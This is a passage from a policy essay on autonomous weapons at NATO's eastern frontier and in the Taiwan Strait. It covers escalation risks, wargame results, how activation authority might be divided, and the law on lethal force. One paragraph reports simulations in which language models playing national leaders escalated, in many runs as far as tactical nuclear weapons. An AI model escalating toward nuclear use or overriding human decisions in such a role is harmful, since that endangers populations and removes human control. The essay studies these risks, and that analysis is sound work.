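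In that version, people still stand between the order and the launch. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls the dead hand a fast and automated system for launching nuclear weapons, which is a stronger claim than the evidence Horowitz describes can support. Some accounts add that Soviet leaders had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis, and that it was meant to calm them. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

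Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is a poor precedent for a frontier that fires automatically. It was meant to respond after headquarters had been destroyed and stopped communicating, whereas a border gun would respond to the first vehicle. It also fits Schelling's argument about commitment badly, because a commitment can deter only an adversary who knows about it, and the Soviet government doesn't seem to have told the Americans about Perimeter.

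### When machines answer machines

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz uses the case to show that a state loses this human check if it trusts its software so much that it removes such officers, or if the officers trust the software too much to question its warnings.

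Petrov had to question only one machine, but on a frontier with automatic weapons on both sides, the machines also react to each other, and they can escalate a clash even when they all work as their designers intended. Suppose a NATO gun fires at a drone that has strayed over the line, and a few rounds land beside a Russian post. A Russian radar traces them and a battery fires back. NATO's network detects the shells, locates the battery and sends attack drones. If each response takes 15 seconds, both sides will have attacked each other's territory within a minute, before the duty officer has reached a minister.

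People who fear such a "flash war" often compare it to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. Prices recovered within the hour, partly because an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Two hostile armies have no authority above them that could impose a pause. Their governments could still call the first minute of fighting a malfunction and use that as an excuse to stop, but only if the weapons had also stopped.

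Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, describes four dangers in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that fears losing a war fought at machine speed may strike first. Fighting may move faster than political leaders can make decisions. Weapons that exploit every opportunity may attack when an enemy deliberately pauses. Russia may mistake a conventional attack for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

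Laird illustrates the risk of escalation with an imagined war in the Baltics around 2030. NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force. Moscow relies on some of the same kinds of networks for its nuclear forces, so it may feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can. This danger depends more on the targets than on the machines, since crewed bombers hitting the same radars would cause much the same fear. Having an officer approve each strike wouldn't remove the danger. Political leaders would have to decide beforehand which targets to leave alone.

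### What the wargames found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, reports on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. Players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve, much as Schelling would have predicted. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation.

The study also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Schelling explained this kind of effect using the small Western garrison in Berlin, which could never have stopped the Soviet army but whose soldiers' deaths would have drawn the United States into the war. A zone that meets an attack with machines loses some of this deterrent effect, though NATO's battlegroups would still be behind it. The players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems as a weaker commitment, so the study doesn't settle the question.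 RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. The study shows that accidental escalation can happen, but can't show how likely it is.

Horowitz's 2019 article draws on security theory and military history to study two features of autonomous weapons, their speed and the loss of human control over choices in battle, as he explains in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that conventional autonomous weapons pose a potentially large risk to stability in a crisis, because fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. But in 2026 he wrote that there was still too little evidence to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically.

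In a 2023 experiment, CSIS randomly divided 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, into two groups that faced the same crisis between nuclear rivals. Only one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI. The two groups' initial responses did not differ significantly, and over 60% of the players in each combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders reckless. But with 29 players the game could easily have missed a real difference, and the rival's moves followed a script. The game also tested how people respond to knowing about a rival's AI, so it doesn't show what happens when two automatic networks shoot at each other.

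*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game that addressed human control more directly. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan and set rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as better or worse trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on what the human teams recommended.

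That is a little alarming, since a weapon's accuracy should affect how much freedom it gets. But each comparison had only about 24 teams on each side, so it may have missed a moderate effect. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. China's apparent preference for escalation or the status quo was what mattered then.

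The reporter in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* played one of China's top generals in a later Hoover Institution game, in the autumn of 2025. His group could switch on an AI hub to defend a naval force. The hub had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, but the hub still malfunctioned and killed American personnel. The game is decent evidence that people in Washington are reluctant to delegate this decision. It doesn't show whether a human veto prevents accidents, because the script called for the accident even with a human in the loop.

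Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended crises and kept losing to opponents that were more willing to escalate. This is the closest these games come to supporting the claim that hesitation invites pressure. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of Payne's simulations. Their own AI players found ways out of a border crisis until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran only three set-ups a few times each, and they say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct*, a simulation of a Taiwan crisis, the humans escalated while the AI played defensively. Because the results depend so much on the design, a frontier commander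 can learn little from them except to be careful about the objective she gives her planning software.

### A second frontier in the Taiwan Strait

American planners have a similar concept for the Pacific, called "Hellscape", which would fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed boats and aircraft if China tried to invade. Rosenberg told Manea that it largely shares the "intellectual DNA" of NATO's plan, since both are meant to stop a quick seizure by a larger force. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has said the drones should delay an invasion for about a month while other forces arrive.

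Speed is a weaker argument for automation in the Taiwan Strait than in air defence. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a ship making 30 kilometres an hour needs more than four hours to cross. That is enough time for an officer to check the ship several times. The stronger argument is that China would try to jam every link between the officer and the drones.

The drones might also be out of contact by design. The Atlantic Council held a two-day wargame, Aquatic Tiger, about autonomous underwater drones with a range of over 1,000 kilometres, which would keep radio silence to stay hidden. That silence would make them very hard to call back. The Belfer Center notes that fully autonomous weapons cut off in this way would have to apply the law of armed conflict, maritime law and the rules of engagement by themselves. This would be difficult even for a person on the spot,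 because China's maritime militia uses vessels that can look like fishing boats.

The rules for avoiding accidents at sea don't fit uncrewed craft well. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that existing agreements either require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting lookouts, or cover only ships and aircraft with crews. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. This might help the other side to believe that a misfire was an accident, though it wouldn't prevent the misfire itself.

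Even the successful use of AI in war could lead to escalation. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, fears that if AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Giving an officer a veto over each drone would not affect this risk.

### Switching a zone on

An automatic zone does nothing until someone activates it, and that decision may matter more than any later veto. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz reports that General Lowin, the German officer at NATO's land command, said the equipment would be activated only under an immediate threat, to limit its effect on civilian life. It also reports him saying that a human must always make the final decision to use a weapon, which is a firmer promise than the one AFP reported.

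He must have meant the weapons, since the sensors have to be on already to detect the threat. The difficulty is recognising an immediate threat in time. According to Rosenberg, Russia assembled between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers under the guise of exercises before invading Ukraine. In other years it has held large exercises near NATO and then sent the troops home. If a government activates its zone for every exercise, it will have live guns on its border for weeks at a time, but if it waits for the first tank to cross, it may be too late.

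The risk of escalation also grows with the length of the activation. If, for illustration, an active zone had a one in 1,000 chance each day of starting a fight by firing at something, the risk would be about 3% over a month and about 31% over a year. Switching the zone off automatically after 48 hours unless a minister renews it would keep the risk low and make someone look at the evidence again.

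Lowin also said that NATO plans no mass removal of residents. People would therefore still be living in the area when the weapons were switched on, and the roads would be full when the software started looking for hostile vehicles. In the earlier example, an empty strip reduced false alarms more than any other measure, but there would be no empty strip on the first day of a war.

The table shows one way in which a government could divide the decision.

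| Situation | What may fire | Who decides | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Interceptors, at drones that an officer has selected | The air-defence commander, shot by shot | After each shot |
| Strong warning of attack | Supervised interceptors against missiles and drones; other weapons only at targets an officer selects | The government | After a day or two, unless renewed |
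| Invasion under way | Also supervised guns, at armoured vehicles in areas free of civilians | A military commander, within limits the government has set | After some hours or a set number of engagements |

Switching the weapons off should probably require less authority than switching them on. If a lieutenant sees a bus in the strip, she shouldn't need a minister's permission to stop the guns, though the minister may want a say before they start again. An enemy would try to forge the order to stop, so the network has to authenticate it, and jamming may keep a genuine order from reaching a drone in flight. A timer inside the drone works despite forgery or jamming.

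In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that, at minimum, a system must not exceed the authority delegated to it. That is a useful test for a zone, but someone still has to make the hard decision about how much authority to delegate.

### Stray drones and people at the fence

Most people and objects that cross a frontier do so in peacetime, when the law on lethal force is stricter. In armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers without waiting for them to threaten anyone. Border guards in peacetime may shoot to kill only when nothing less will protect life. It would therefore be unlawful in peacetime to shoot a Russian soldier who had crossed by mistake, even if a sensor had identified the soldier correctly.

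East Germany guarded its border with mines and with devices that sprayed metal fragments when a fugitive disturbed a wire. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's convictions of three former East German leaders over deaths at that border, and it treated the mines and automatic devices as part of a practice that flagrantly violated the right to life. Those victims were trying to leave their own country, whereas NATO is guarding against invaders. But in peacetime, that purpose doesn't make it lawful to use a machine that shoots anyone who touches a wire.

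States have more freedom to shoot down a drone over their own territory than a crewed aircraft, because no one is on board. They still have to consider the danger to people on the ground, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A state needs further justification to strike back at the country that sent the drone. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and that force must be necessary and proportionate.

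On the night of 9 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace over several hours. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, and Poland called for consultations with its allies. Polish media later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a drone, had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki. People made each of those decisions. Human control did not make the interception safe, but it left the governments free to treat the incursion as something short of war.

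The Latvian case of May 2026, when a Ukrainian drone hit the empty fuel depot, is more difficult. Ruitenberg reports that Latvia and Poland have both faced drones coming from the direction of Russia. A network might well have attributed this one to Russia as a result.

Mistaking who owns the drone hardly matters for interception, because the depot needs protection from it either way. But if the network also fired back at the apparent launch site, the same mistake could lead to an attack on Russia over a Ukrainian drone. Automatic interception and automatic return fire may use the same radar and software, but their risks are so different that the case for delegating interception does not support delegating return fire.

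### When a veto weakens deterrence

Requiring human approval weakens deterrence when an attacker can send more drones than officers can review and expect the rest to get through. Supervised or automatic interception is better in that case, and it carries relatively little risk of escalation as long as it hits only uncrewed objects over the defender's own land.

In a ground invasion, a deeper defensive zone gives defenders more time to check before they fire. At 40 kilometres an hour, an armoured column needs 45 minutes to cross a zone 30 kilometres deep. Using one of those minutes for a check does little harm to the defence and may prevent a war over a lost patrol. But NATO has promised to defend every inch of its territory, and the Estonian town of Narva lies directly on the border, across a river from Russia, so the defenders have no such depth there. The promise therefore creates the most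 pressure for automatic fire at Narva, where a mistake would also endanger the most civilians.

The officer's decision is also unlikely to be the slowest human one. She needs 20 seconds, while a cabinet may need a day and an alliance of 32 governments longer. An attacker hoping for a fait accompli would be counting on ministers to decide slowly. A government that wants to remove that incentive to attack can agree in advance on what evidence will activate the zone and who may act on it, while keeping the officer's veto.

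The remaining problem is what the guns should do when they lose contact with headquarters. If they hold fire, an attacker will jam them, but if they fire freely, a storm that cuts the link could set them firing automatically on a quiet border. Perimeter suggests a third option. By most accounts, when it lost contact with the leadership, it passed the decision to other people. A frontier network, once a government had activated it, could likewise pass the authority to fire to a local crew with their own camera and switch. The crew would be frightened and would see less of the wider situation than headquarters did, but they could still recognise a civilian vehicle such as a bus, and an attacker would still have to expect them to fire.
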